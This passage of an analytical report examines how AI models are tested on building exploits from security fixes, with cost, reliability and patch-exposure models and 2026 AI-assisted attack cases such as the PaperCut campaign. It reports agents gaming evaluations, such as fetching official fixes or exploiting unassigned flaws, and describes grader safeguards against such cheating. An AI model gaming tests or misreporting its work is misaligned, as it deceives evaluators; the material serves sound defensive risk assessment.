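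Failed runs are a bigger problem, because they have no finishing time to average. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models a crashing input for each of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, and asked for a working exploit within two hours. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only 15, presumably among the easiest. Averaging only the successful runs makes Opus 4.6, the older model, look three times as fast, at 18 minutes compared with 55 for Mythos Preview.

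Measuring success within a time limit avoids this problem, because every flaw stays in the denominator. Mythos Preview triggered more than half of the 18 Firefox flaws within 40 minutes, so the median time to a crash was under 40 minutes. It exploited fewer than half, so there is no median time to an exploit. Medical researchers who follow patients for a fixed period report such a median as "not reached", and testers could do the same.

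The time limit can greatly change the result. When Wang and colleagues extended the ExploitGym limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept adding exploits well after two hours. A 30-minute test would have understated the difference between them, and the two-hour test still undercounted the exploits Mythos Preview could produce.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead limits each model to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit penalises models whose provider happens to be slow that day, and that a cost limit penalises models with expensive tokens. These are good reasons for using a turn limit to compare the models' underlying ability, but a threat assessment also needs to measure price and speed, because an attacker has to pay the provider's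 prices and wait for its servers. Under the same turn limit, an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and 77 cents with MiniMax M2.7. Lee and Brumley do record cost and time, so an assessor can recover most of the information that the turn limit leaves out.

### Measuring cost

The cost of the runs that worked is a poor guide to what an exploit costs, because an attacker usually can't tell in advance which runs will work. The full figure is:

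cost per success = (number of runs × average cost per run) ÷ number of flaws exploited.

In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $23 on average. Its runs on all 898 flaws cost about $35 each, or roughly $31,000 in total, and produced 120 exploits. Counting failed runs, each exploit cost about $260, or 11 times as much as the average successful run. For Opus 4.6, the average successful run cost $8, and each exploit cost about $1,300 counting failed runs.

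Xiao and colleagues report a cost of $15,700 for eight Windows exploits, or about $2,000 each, but don't state whether this includes failed trials. If it covers all 63 trials, each trial cost about $250, close to the $204 that Lee and Brumley report for an average run of the same model. If it covers only eight successful trials, and the other 55 cost as much each, the total was about $124,000, or more than $15,000 per exploit. The first reading is more plausible, but researchers should state whether a published cost includes failed trials.

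Lee and Brumley's own figures give a similar price. They ran Mythos Preview three times on each of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it exploited 18 of them. At $204 per run, the 123 runs come to about $1,400 per exploited flaw.

The software around the model also affects the price. GPT-5.5 cost $51 per run in Lee and Brumley's own test program and $10 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It built its only complete exploit in a Codex run that cost $17.80, but that was one success in 123 runs across the 41 flaws, so the cost per success was about $1,200.

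These averages apply to attackers who try every flaw. Attackers could pay less by concentrating on the kinds of flaw that a model handles well. Those who want to exploit one particular flaw could pay for many failed attempts and never get an exploit.

### Repeating the trials

After the first stage of the Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues ran the three best models 50 times on each flaw, again asking for a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials on seven of the 18 flaws. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. With three trials per flaw, Mythos Preview had led Opus 4.8 by 14 to 11, so the additional trials showed a much larger difference in reliability.

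The two results are compatible because a few retries can turn an unreliable model into a successful one. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each independent trial, its chance of at least one success in *k* trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds in 20% of trials has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, and is nearly certain to in 50. An attacker needs only one success, since a working exploit can be copied. Low repeatability therefore matters mainly because it raises cost and waiting time. At a 20% success rate, an attacker pays for five runs per success on average.

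The formula applies to one flaw at a time, and using a model's average score as *p* can give badly wrong estimates. In Pu and colleagues' two runs on 100 Linux flaws, the agent succeeded on similar totals (56 and 52), but 11 of the successes came only in the first run and seven only in the second. If every flaw had had the same 54% chance each time, the agent would have succeeded on about 90 of the 100 within three runs. It succeeded on 64, and further attempts added none. Success on some flaws was a matter of luck, while about a third were out of the agent's reach however often it tried. Flaws that depend on the precise timing of two operations were especially hard, with a success rate of 29% in the first run compared with 64% for the rest.

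Even after 50 successes in 50 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The 50-trial experiment covered only crashes. For exploits, Xiao and colleagues ran three trials per flaw, so there is no comparable evidence on how consistently Mythos Preview can build them. In Lee and Brumley's test, Mythos Preview succeeded in two of three runs on the median flaw among those it exploited at least once.

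A model's consistency in building an exploit is separate from the reliability of the finished exploit. An exploit that crashes its target half the time may alert the owner and ruin the attacker's chance. Lee and Brumley give credit for a capability only if the submitted code demonstrates it in three rounds, with the program's memory arranged differently each time. This excludes exploits that worked once by luck, but also some that a patient attacker could still use.

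### From a crash to a working exploit

The gap between models widens sharply after the crash. The table combines Xiao and colleagues' results with those of Lee and Brumley, who also supplied the fix. A flaw counts if the model succeeded in any of three trials.

| Target | Model | Flaws tested | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine | Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox engine | Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
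| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Windows kernel | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Chrome engine | Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 18 |
| Chrome engine | GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 0 |
| Chrome engine | Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 0 |

Mythos Preview turned about half of its crashes into exploits on each of the three targets, while the other models turned very few or none. A test that stops at the crash, as CyberGym does, doesn't measure the stage where these models differ most.

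A pass mark for finished exploits has the opposite weakness, because it hides how far each model got. All eight publicly available models in Lee and Brumley's main test scored zero, but they did not all fail at the same point. ExploitBench divides the work into 16 steps, from running the changed code, through triggering the flaw and gaining limited control inside the engine, to running the attacker's own code. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the engine on 16 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 13, Opus 4.7 on 12 and Haiku 4.5 on none. In several of Xiao and colleagues' trials, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of a Windows exploit but could not combine them. Partial results give an assessor earlier warning that the next model may succeed. Partial exploits may also help a skilled attacker who can finish them by hand.

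A conversion rate of 100% is unrealistic, because some flaws can crash a program without offering any way to control it. This is probably one reason Mythos Preview exploited only 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym, many of which were found by fuzzing tools. Testers can include fewer such flaws by choosing ones that people have already exploited, but those are also the most likely to have public exploits in a model's training data.

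Conversion also depends on which defences are switched on. Modern systems make exploits harder, for example by placing code at unpredictable memory addresses. Wang and colleagues ran the main ExploitGym test with such defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. A score without the defences that real systems use is therefore mainly useful for comparing models. Lee and Brumley left Chrome's normal defences on, so their 18 exploits are more impressive than they look as a raw share.

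### Checking what the model did

In their Firefox tests, Xiao and colleagues applied CyberGym's rule to exploits as well as crashes, so a submission had to work on the vulnerable build and fail on the fixed one. The two builds came from successive releases, and 15 of the 18 fixes shipped in the same release, so an exploit for one flaw could have passed as an exploit for another. The researchers used a language model and manual inspection to remove duplicates. Testers could avoid most of this work by building the program from the code just before and just after the single change that fixes the flaw.

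Models often reach the goal through a flaw other than the assigned one. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview gained control in 226 tasks but used a different flaw in 69 of them. GPT-5.5 gained control in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90. In some cases, a model abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Such results belong in a separate count because they are evidence of an ability to discover flaws.

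Wang and colleagues used AI judges to decide which flaw a run had exploited, and compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched the experts' every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the only judge for Mythos Preview's runs, made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated flaw. At that error rate, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the overall result.

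A grader also has to withstand cheating, because a model rewarded for a result may find a shortcut to it. Xiao and colleagues used several safeguards:

- The Firefox exploits had to read a random secret from a file that the JavaScript engine normally can't reach, so the model could not guess the answer.
- On Windows, the grader rebuilt each submission from its source code and ran it as an ordinary user on a fresh machine that the model had never touched.
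- The check for higher privileges included a random code that changed with every run, so the model could not print the expected output in advance.
- A language model then read the record of the run, repeated the exploit and looked for tampering with the grader.

Answers can leak easily in tests of AI-written patches. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which one agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another copied an earlier related fix from the project's history, and a third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct answer. The test setup could also make models look worse than they were. A hidden background check stalled some commands, and telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 points. Testers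 therefore need to read a sample of both failed and successful runs.

### How much weight the results can bear

Eight exploits from 18 flaws is a rate of 44%, but with so few flaws the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 66%. The interval for the eight Windows exploits from 21 flaws is about 21% to 59%. Neither test can distinguish a model that exploits a quarter of such flaws from one that exploits more than half. More trials on the same flaws would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which flaws happened to be in the test.

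These intervals are calculated as if the flaws were a random sample of similar ones. All 18 Firefox flaws come from one component and two releases, so the result is weaker evidence about other software than the interval implies. ExploitGym's 157 out of 898 has a much narrower interval, about 15% to 20%, though for a different task.

The difference between models is better established than their individual rates. If two models were equally capable, a gap as large as eight to two among 18 flaws would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and one as large as eight to zero on Windows would arise well under 1% of the time.

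Several conditions in the study made the models' work easier than an attacker's. Xiao and colleagues identified the security fix for the models, ran Firefox's engine outside the full browser, used Firefox builds with added memory checks, and set the Windows machine to crash as soon as a model triggered a memory flaw. They also chose Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, so Mythos Preview never had to finish an exploit before a real release. They state that the Windows flaws came after every model's training cutoff but don't say the same of the Firefox flaws, so training data may have helped with some of those.

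Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for the tests. This is the right choice for measuring what someone could do with a model after stealing it or getting around its safeguards, but ordinary customers would not get the same results. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of attempts, and in the rest the model made no progress towards an exploit.

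Anthropic was testing its own product, so outside checks matter, and ExploitBench comes closest to one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd wrote it, published their code, and found a similar exploitation rate on a different browser engine, though they needed Anthropic's agreement to use Mythos Preview. ExploitGym is less independent because its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although academics designed it.

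The ExploitBench numbers also differ between sources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports 21 exploits for Mythos with occasional hints and two for GPT-5.5, whereas the paper reports 16 for Mythos and none for GPT-5.5 in runs with hints. Lee and Brumley collected five runs per flaw for Anthropic's models but counted only three of them, so a different choice of runs could explain part of the difference in Mythos's count. Brumley told the magazine that the results might not apply to web applications.

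### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

In its advisories, Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and IT departments can use the ratings to decide what to patch first. Of the 21 Windows flaws, Microsoft had rated 14 as "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview used 13 of these 14 to crash the machine and built a full exploit for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues conclude that Microsoft calibrates its ratings to human researchers and may have to change the ratings.

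The crashes are weak evidence for this, because the ratings concern exploitation and a crash is only a step towards it. The exploits are weak evidence too. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, but only seven flaws had a higher rating, so at least one of the eight had a lower rating. Xiao and colleagues don't give the ratings of all eight. If six or seven of the eight had a higher rating, Microsoft's ratings would have predicted the model's successes very well.

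Microsoft's ratings may also be accurate forecasts even when a model can exploit a flaw, since attackers leave most exploitable flaws alone. The worry behind the finding is still reasonable. If a flaw is rated low because an exploit would take an expert months, and a model can now build one in a day, owners who patch low-rated flaws last will leave it open for too long. A larger test could settle this by comparing exploitation rates across Microsoft's categories.

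### Single cases and newer models

The best-known figure for AI speed comes from a much smaller experiment. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security specialist Himanshu Anand took 30 minutes, with a language model's help, to build a working exploit from a set of fixes for React, a widely used web framework. The exploit could make an application stop responding but did not give Anand control of it, and he tried it only on a test application on his own machine. Because he has more than ten years of experience and chose the case himself, his result shows that an expert can work this fast on a suitable flaw, but not how often others would.

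Another single case was much slower. In Elastic Security Labs' *Patch diff to SYSTEM*, a researcher used Claude Opus 4.5 to study a Windows fix from January 2026. The model located one of the patched flaws within minutes, but a working exploit took many nights and weekends of human guidance. The researcher attributes much of the delay to his own unfamiliarity with that part of Windows. Reports of this kind should give the human hours as well as the model's time, because either figure alone would mislead readers about how fast the attack was and how much expert work it needed.

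Models have improved since Anthropic's study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an October 2026 run in which an unreleased model searched the current Linux kernel for unknown flaws and exploited them. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw exploited. That includes the cost of finding the flaws, yet it is less than the $2,000 per Windows exploit that Mythos Preview cost when given the fix. The comparison is loose because Linux source code is public and the OpenAI system could choose the most promising of 2,308 leads, while Anthropic's models had a fixed list. OpenAI was also testing its own model. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed successes had used a different flaw from the assigned one, and OpenAI then added an independent check.

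The security company Hacktron tested a later stage of the work in *php2shell*. It gave five models a working exploit for two flaws in the programming language PHP and asked them to adapt it to one website installation. Claude Mythos 5.1 took 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 hours 10 minutes. GLM 5.3, an open model, got the exploit to work locally but had not broken into the target after more than 20 hours, and two other open models failed at the first step. This is one test on one target, but if each new target needs hours of adaptation, the time and cost of developing the first exploit are only part of what a large campaign would require.

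## From a test score to an estimate of added exposure

Claude Mythos Preview needed about half a day to build its eight Firefox exploits. How much that speed would help attackers depends on how many systems are still unpatched when an exploit is ready. The model below relates exploit development time to the number of unpatched systems. It uses deliberately simple curves for illustration and is not a published method or a forecast.

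Let *U*(*t*) be the share of systems still unpatched *t* days after disclosure, and *T* the day on which a working exploit first exists. The exposure of an average system is the area under the curve from that day onward:

*E*(*T*) = ∫ *U*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = *T* to infinity.

The unit is system-days. A system that stays unpatched for ten days after the exploit appears has an exposure of ten.

Suppose AI moves *T* from day 30 to half a day after disclosure. In the slow case, owners patch half of the remaining systems every 43 days, which is Verizon's median for flaws in CISA's catalogue. In the fast case, they patch 90% of the remaining systems every seven days. The formulas are:

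slow: *U*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/43), so *E*(*T*) = (43 / ln 2) × 2^(−*T*/43);

fast: *U*(*t*) = 10^(−*t*/7), so *E*(*T*) = (7 / ln 10) × 10^(−*T*/7).

| Patching | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit after half a day | Added system-days | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.2 | 61.5 | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| Fast | 0.0002 | 2.6 | 2.6 | Over 16,000 |
| Never, counted over one year | 335 | 364.5 | 29.5 | 1.09 |

For curves of this shape, an exploit that arrives *d* days sooner multiplies exposure by 2^(*d*/*h*), where *h* is the time owners take to patch half of the remaining systems. Earlier exploits therefore increase exposure by the largest proportion where patching is fast. Owners who patch quickly were safe because exploits took weeks, and they lose nearly all of that protection. Systems that nobody patches gain the most days of exposure, but they were already exposed for most of the year. The larger danger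 to these systems is that attackers will exploit flaws that nobody would otherwise have exploited, or that more people will attack them.

The slow curve is probably too optimistic, because every system on it eventually gets the patch. If 20% never do and the rest follow the curve, exposure over a year rises from about 97 system-days to 122, a factor of only 1.25. The systems that are never patched then account for most of the total.

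### The Windows Autopatch schedule

The fast case resembles the Windows Autopatch schedule that Xiao and colleagues cite, in which the service offers an update to 90% of devices within seven days. But devices may not install an update as soon as it is offered, and Autopatch releases updates in steps. Goossens and Calla's *Simplifying Update Management with Autopatch* divides an organisation's devices, apart from a test group, into a first group of 1%, a fast group of 9% and a broad group of 90%. The presets in Microsoft's *Windows update policies* offer the update to these groups on days 1, 6 and 9, with deadlines two, two and five days later.

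With those presets, 90% of the devices have not been offered the update by day 7. Organisations can change the settings, which may explain why Xiao and colleagues give a faster schedule. They also write that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any device received the update. This holds for the broad group, but the test group gets the update immediately.

An exploit built in half a day would create about 8 system-days of exposure if every device installed the update on the day it was offered, and about 13 if every device waited for the deadline. The smooth curve gave 2.6, so it understates the exposure from a fast exploit by a factor of three to five. It assumes that many devices get the patch in the first few days, but the real schedule holds most of them back so that faults show up on a few machines first.

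The smooth curve also exaggerates the proportional effect. Microsoft's *Windows quality updates* sets a target of keeping 95% of eligible devices on the latest update, so some devices can lag behind. Suppose 5% of devices were still open on day 30 and stayed open for another 30 days. An exploit on day 30 would then create 1.5 system-days of exposure. An exploit at half a day instead would multiply that exposure by seven to ten, which is still a large increase but far below the factor of 16,000 from the smooth curve.

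Microsoft has shortened the part of the delay spent waiting for restarts. According to *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026), administrators typically allow three to five days for a restart after installation. Since May 2026, Autopatch has by default given eligible devices hotpatches, which take effect without a restart, except in months when a new baseline requires one. Four companies that Microsoft chose as examples, with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each, reported reaching 90% compliance in half the previous time. Hotpatching doesn't change the staged offers, so with the presets above it could cut exposure from about 13 system-days to 8. Cutting it further would require administrators to shorten the stages too.

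Few organisations approach the fast case across all their software. Verizon found that even the best performers close only 30–40% of known exploited flaws in the first week, according to an article that the security company Picus contributed to The Hacker News.

### When the clock starts

If a fix is public before disclosure, the estimate should start from the date of the fix. Tran and colleagues found that open-source fixes appeared a median of 18 days before their CVE records. If a model builds an exploit half a day after such a fix appears, and nobody can install the fix until disclosure, every system is exposed for the 17.5 days before disclosure. Exposure then rises from 2.6 system-days to 20.5 in the fast case, and from 61.5 to 79.5 in the slow case. For an organisation that patches quickly, a fix published early adds far more exposure than a few hours' difference in how quickly two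 models build the exploit.

But the assumption that nobody can install the fix before disclosure is often false. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked Linux kernel fixes into the kernel branches used by Android. It found 397 pairs of a flaw and a branch where the branch received the fix later than the main kernel or had not received it at all. Only 188 of those pairs were still unpatched when the CVE record appeared.

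In 106 of those 188 cases, the fix arrived later, after a median of 20.9 days. In the other 82, it had not arrived when the researchers checked, and the median wait had already reached 86.4 days. During such a wait, *U*(*t*) stays at 1, however careful the phone's owner is, because there is no fix to install.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The sums so far credit the AI model with every day between half a day and day 30. If somebody else publishes an exploit on day 3, the model adds only the days before that. Let *T*₁ be the day the exploit exists with the model and *T*₀ the day it would have existed without it. Then:

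added exposure = *E*(*T*₁) − *E*(*T*₀) if *T*₁ is earlier than *T*₀; otherwise 0.

With *T*₀ = 3, the added exposure falls from 23.3 system-days to 2.4 in the slow case, and from 2.6 to 1.4 in the fast case. The correction is much larger for slow patchers because most of their exposure comes after the first few days, when the other exploit would have been available anyway.

*T*₀ is hard to choose. The most extreme figure comes from *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which uses the Zero Day Clock, a dataset on exploitation times. In that dataset, the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Taken at face value, this would mean that a fast model adds nothing for at least half of exploited flaws. But the dataset covers only flaws that somebody exploited, includes attacks that began before disclosure, and has had little time to record slow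 cases from 2026. For one-days alone, Mandiant's 2023 data put the median between a week and a month. That range implies about 6 to 23 added system-days of exposure in the slow case and 2.3 to 2.6 in the fast one.

An assessor also has to decide what "without the model" means. If the comparison is with a world that has no capable AI, *T*₀ comes from older data. If the question is whether to release one more model, *T*₀ has to include what attackers can already do with competing models. The added exposure estimated this second way shrinks with every comparable release, even while the total danger grows. An exploit that a state agency keeps secret shouldn't count towards *T*₀ for criminals, who can't use it.

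For some flaws, nobody else would ever have built an exploit, so the model adds all 61.5 system-days in the slow case. Suppose the model builds exploits for ten slowly patched flaws. Without it, five would have had an exploit on day 3, three on day 30 and two never. The model adds about 20 system-days per flaw on average, and the last two flaws account for 60% of the total. These proportions are invented, but they show why the number of flaws that become exploitable can matter more than speed.

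### Breadth: which flaws become worth exploiting

A financially motivated attacker needs a return on an exploit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express this as:

value = profit per exploited system × number of systems − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

They use the formula to explain why attackers neglect rarely used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If attackers earned an average of $20 per affected system, an exploit that cost $50,000 would need 2,500 victims to pay for itself. At $2,000, roughly what Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost, it would need 100. (The $20 and the $50,000 are invented.)

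A one-day exploit works only on systems that are still unpatched, so an earlier exploit can reach more of them. Of 10,000 systems in the fast case, about 8,500 are still unpatched after half a day and probably none after 30 days. An early exploit may therefore make a flaw in well-maintained software worth attacking, even if the exploit is no cheaper.

Tests can measure the cost part of Carlini and colleagues' formula. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) calculates how many flaws a system exploits per $1,000 on ExploitGym, the test that starts from a crashing input. GPT-5.5 exploited 4.19 flaws per $1,000, or $239 per exploit. Two configurations built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, exploited about 19 and 9, or $53 and $116 per exploit. An attacker who starts with only a fix would pay more, because they would first need a crashing input.

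Attackers won't necessarily target more flaws when exploits cost less to develop. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes data from before language models in which a handful of flaws accounted for the vast majority of attacks, and attackers took about 600 days to replace old exploits with new ones. If attackers still earn enough from existing exploits, they will leave most new ones unused.

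Mosk (2026) studied a related question in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, comparing the large US companies that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, but the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, mainly because fewer of the flaws were already being exploited when they were disclosed.

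So a larger supply of disclosed flaws did not by itself produce more attacks. But the model was available for defence and not to the general public, so Mosk's result can't show what attackers would do with exploits that cheap. The companies he studied also make some of the most widely used software, whereas Carlini and colleagues expect the biggest change in obscure products.

Exposure also can't simply be added up across flaws, because a server with two exploitable flaws is not twice as exposed as a server with one. The ability to exploit more flaws matters most for a system that had no exploitable flaw before, and less for one that was already open in several ways.

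### Access: how many people can attack

Xiao and colleagues argue that the main constraint on exploiting one-days is now a few thousand dollars and access to a model, which "expands the pool of capable N-day attackers dramatically". Their cost figures support the claim about the constraint better than the claim about the pool, because nobody has counted the people who want to commit such attacks, have the money, and lacked only an exploit. More attackers may also compete for the same victims, so doubling their number would probably less than double the number of break-ins.

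Access depends on safeguards as well as price. The Hacker News article claims that Anthropic's public models built exploits with their safeguards on, but Xiao and colleagues had turned the safeguards off, so their result doesn't show how many customers could get the same help. Access to open-weight models is much less uncertain, since users can remove the safeguards themselves.

The exploit is also only part of an attack's cost. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) usefully divides that cost into developing the exploit, the risk of detection, and the other tactics an attack requires, but its model sets the second and third costs as multiples of the first. Under that model, if AI made an exploit 90% cheaper, the whole attack would become 90% cheaper, even though lowering an exploit's price doesn't make it harder for defenders to notice. If the exploit and everything else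 each cost $20,000, and only the exploit became 90% cheaper, the total would fall from $40,000 to $22,000, a saving of 45%.

### From exposure to expected break-ins

Speed, breadth and access enter a single estimate at different points:

expected break-ins = sum over exploitable flaws of *N* × *E* × *r* × *s*.

For each flaw, *N* is the number of affected systems, *E* the exposure per system, *r* the number of attempts per open system per day, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Speed raises *E*, breadth adds flaws to the sum, and access raises *r*. An assessor finds what AI adds by subtracting the total without it from the total with it. The formula treats *r* as constant, but attackers often rush to use a new exploit. The early days may therefore be more dangerous than later ones, in which case the formula understates the importance of speed.

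| Term | Measurements that inform it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Day an exploit exists with the model | Time to a working exploit, including preparation | Time to adapt it to real targets |
| Day it would exist otherwise | Past exploitation times for one-days | Private exploits; flaws that nobody has attacked |
| Share still unpatched | Rollout schedules and patching surveys | Systems that nobody manages or counts |
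| Number of flaws with an exploit | Reproduction scores for working exploits; cost per success | Which exploits attackers would bother to use |
| Attempts per open system | Price, refusals and human hours per exploit | How many people would try, and how fast they could find targets |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Repeated runs of the exploit; simulated attacks on whole networks | Delivery to defended systems, and detection |

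Reproduction tests provide almost no information about the last two rows, and simulated attacks provide a little. Mosk cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't measure how often defenders would have noticed and stopped the attack.

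### How published risk models compare

The closest published model, from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), predates AI that is good at writing exploits. It replaces the single day *T* with a curve for the share of flaws that have an exploit by each day, and multiplies this by the share of systems still unpatched. The patching curve is exponential, with half of systems patched after about 100 days. With historical data, the share of systems open to an existing exploit peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

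Lohn and Jackson then imagine instant exploits and patch deployment that is five times as fast. If we leave out the time developers need to write the patch, their curves imply about 85 system-days of exposure at the historical pace, 144 with instant exploits, and 29 with both instant exploits and faster deployment. Instant exploits alone thus increase exposure by a factor of 1.7, close to the slow case above. The drop to 29 supports their conclusion that faster deployment could more than make up for instant exploits.

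The exploit curve's absolute numbers are too high for ordinary flaws. The curve implies that nearly 80% of flaws have an exploit after a year, whereas *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* found public exploit code for about 4.1% of CVE numbers. The curve is based on a public exploit database and one private developer's holdings, so it's better suited to flaws that exploit writers already care about. It is useful for estimating how quickly exploits appear, but of little use for estimating what share of flaws will have one.

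Newer risk models cover the rest of the attack but not whether attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success, and the damage from each success. It follows the six-step method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which starts with scenarios and a baseline without AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if an AI model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Two of the nine scenarios involve ransomware groups that enter through flaws in internet-facing applications. Murray and colleagues considered CyberGym and CVE-Bench but used two other benchmarks, so their estimates can't be applied directly to a reproduction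 score.

AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across them. This fits with treating speed, breadth and access separately, since a test of only one would miss much of the change. The estimates come from nine human experts for one scenario and from language models simulating experts for the others. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

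*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product of attack volume, success probability and harm, and subtracts the baseline. It adds a multiplier for how a developer releases the model, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. The multiplier is a convenient way to include access, but all its values are the researchers' illustrative guesses.

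Their model also allows for alternative ways in. If attackers can use either phishing or a software flaw, the chance of getting in is:

1 − (1 − *p*_phishing) × (1 − *p*_flaw).

If phishing works 60% of the time against some organisation, and AI raises the chance of entry through a flaw from 10% to 50%, the overall chance of entry rises from 64% to 80%. That is a much smaller change than the fivefold improvement in exploitation. The exposure formula does not include this further counterfactual correction. The correction matters little for a server that receives no email and has no user to deceive.

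Neither of these newer models includes a date for the exploit or a patching curve, so they could account for exposure only through the number of attempts or their chance of success. The experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the probability of success at each step. A better reproduction test would narrow the estimates for building an exploit but would do little to settle how many people would use it.

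## What AI-built attacks in 2026 show

Reproduction tests show whether a model can build an exploit, but not whether attackers use models this way or what they achieve. Three cases from the second half of 2026 offer some evidence: a campaign against the print-management software PaperCut, an attack system that Google calls exploit_agent, and a rush of exploits for two flaws in the programming language PHP. Only the PaperCut case includes a victim count.

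### The PaperCut campaign

Schools and offices use PaperCut to track and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker released emergency patches for two flaws that, according to SC Media, attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian and apparently had no exploit yet began to develop one with AI's help.

GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attacks through a network of sensors, had been tracking the attacker's server since July. Its report *Agents Gone Wild* says that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a first victim's server in just under four hours. Two hours later, they had administrator control of an entire Windows network. They eventually broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

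Mandiant's time-to-exploit figures would miss this campaign, as they missed the later attacks on SharePoint, because other attackers had exploited the flaws before the fix was released.

News reports disagree about who built the exploit. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* reports that the attacker built it and then handed the break-ins to AI agents. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that the AI tools also developed and tested exploits. GreyNoise writes that the attacker used AI "to develop, test, and use exploits", but in its account the hundreds of agents appear only after the exploit had worked in a private lab. AI therefore helped a person build the exploit, and the agents then used it on victims. GreyNoise's account does not make clear how much of the exploit the person built.

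Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* adds detail from files the attacker left on a publicly readable server, including progress notes that an AI assistant apparently wrote so that later sessions could continue the work. The notes mention a task "requested by user" and a scan "interrupted by user". They also show that the work included collecting PaperCut's advisories, comparing patched and unpatched versions, and reproducing the flaw in a lab before any attacks began. This is good evidence that attackers now use AI to build exploits from published fixes.

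The attack is weaker evidence that the fix alone was enough to build an exploit. The project also searched for existing public research, and Hindustan Times reports that security researchers had built working attacks with AI within a day of the disclosure. If the attacker found somebody else's exploit, the four hours partly measure how fast AI can adapt an existing one.

When the project's own exploit proved unreliable, the attacker added a Metasploit module for PaperCut. The module must have been public by 9 September, when Blackpoint Cyber published its findings, so starting on 31 August gave the attacker a lead of at most nine days over somebody who waited for it. A nine-day lead adds an average of about 8 days of exposure per system if owners patch half of the remaining systems every 43 days, and less than one day if they patch 90% every week.

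The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models are openly available, inside OpenAI's Codex tool. In Lee and Brumley's main test, no publicly available model built a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine. PaperCut, a web application, was probably an easier target because exploiting it did not require precise control of a program's memory. Tests on browsers and operating systems may therefore understate what ordinary models can do against business web software. However, GreyNoise links the DeepSeek model only to the agents that carried out the break-ins, and the recovered files don't show which model made every change to the code, so a stronger model could have helped write the exploit.

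### Speed and scale after the first victim

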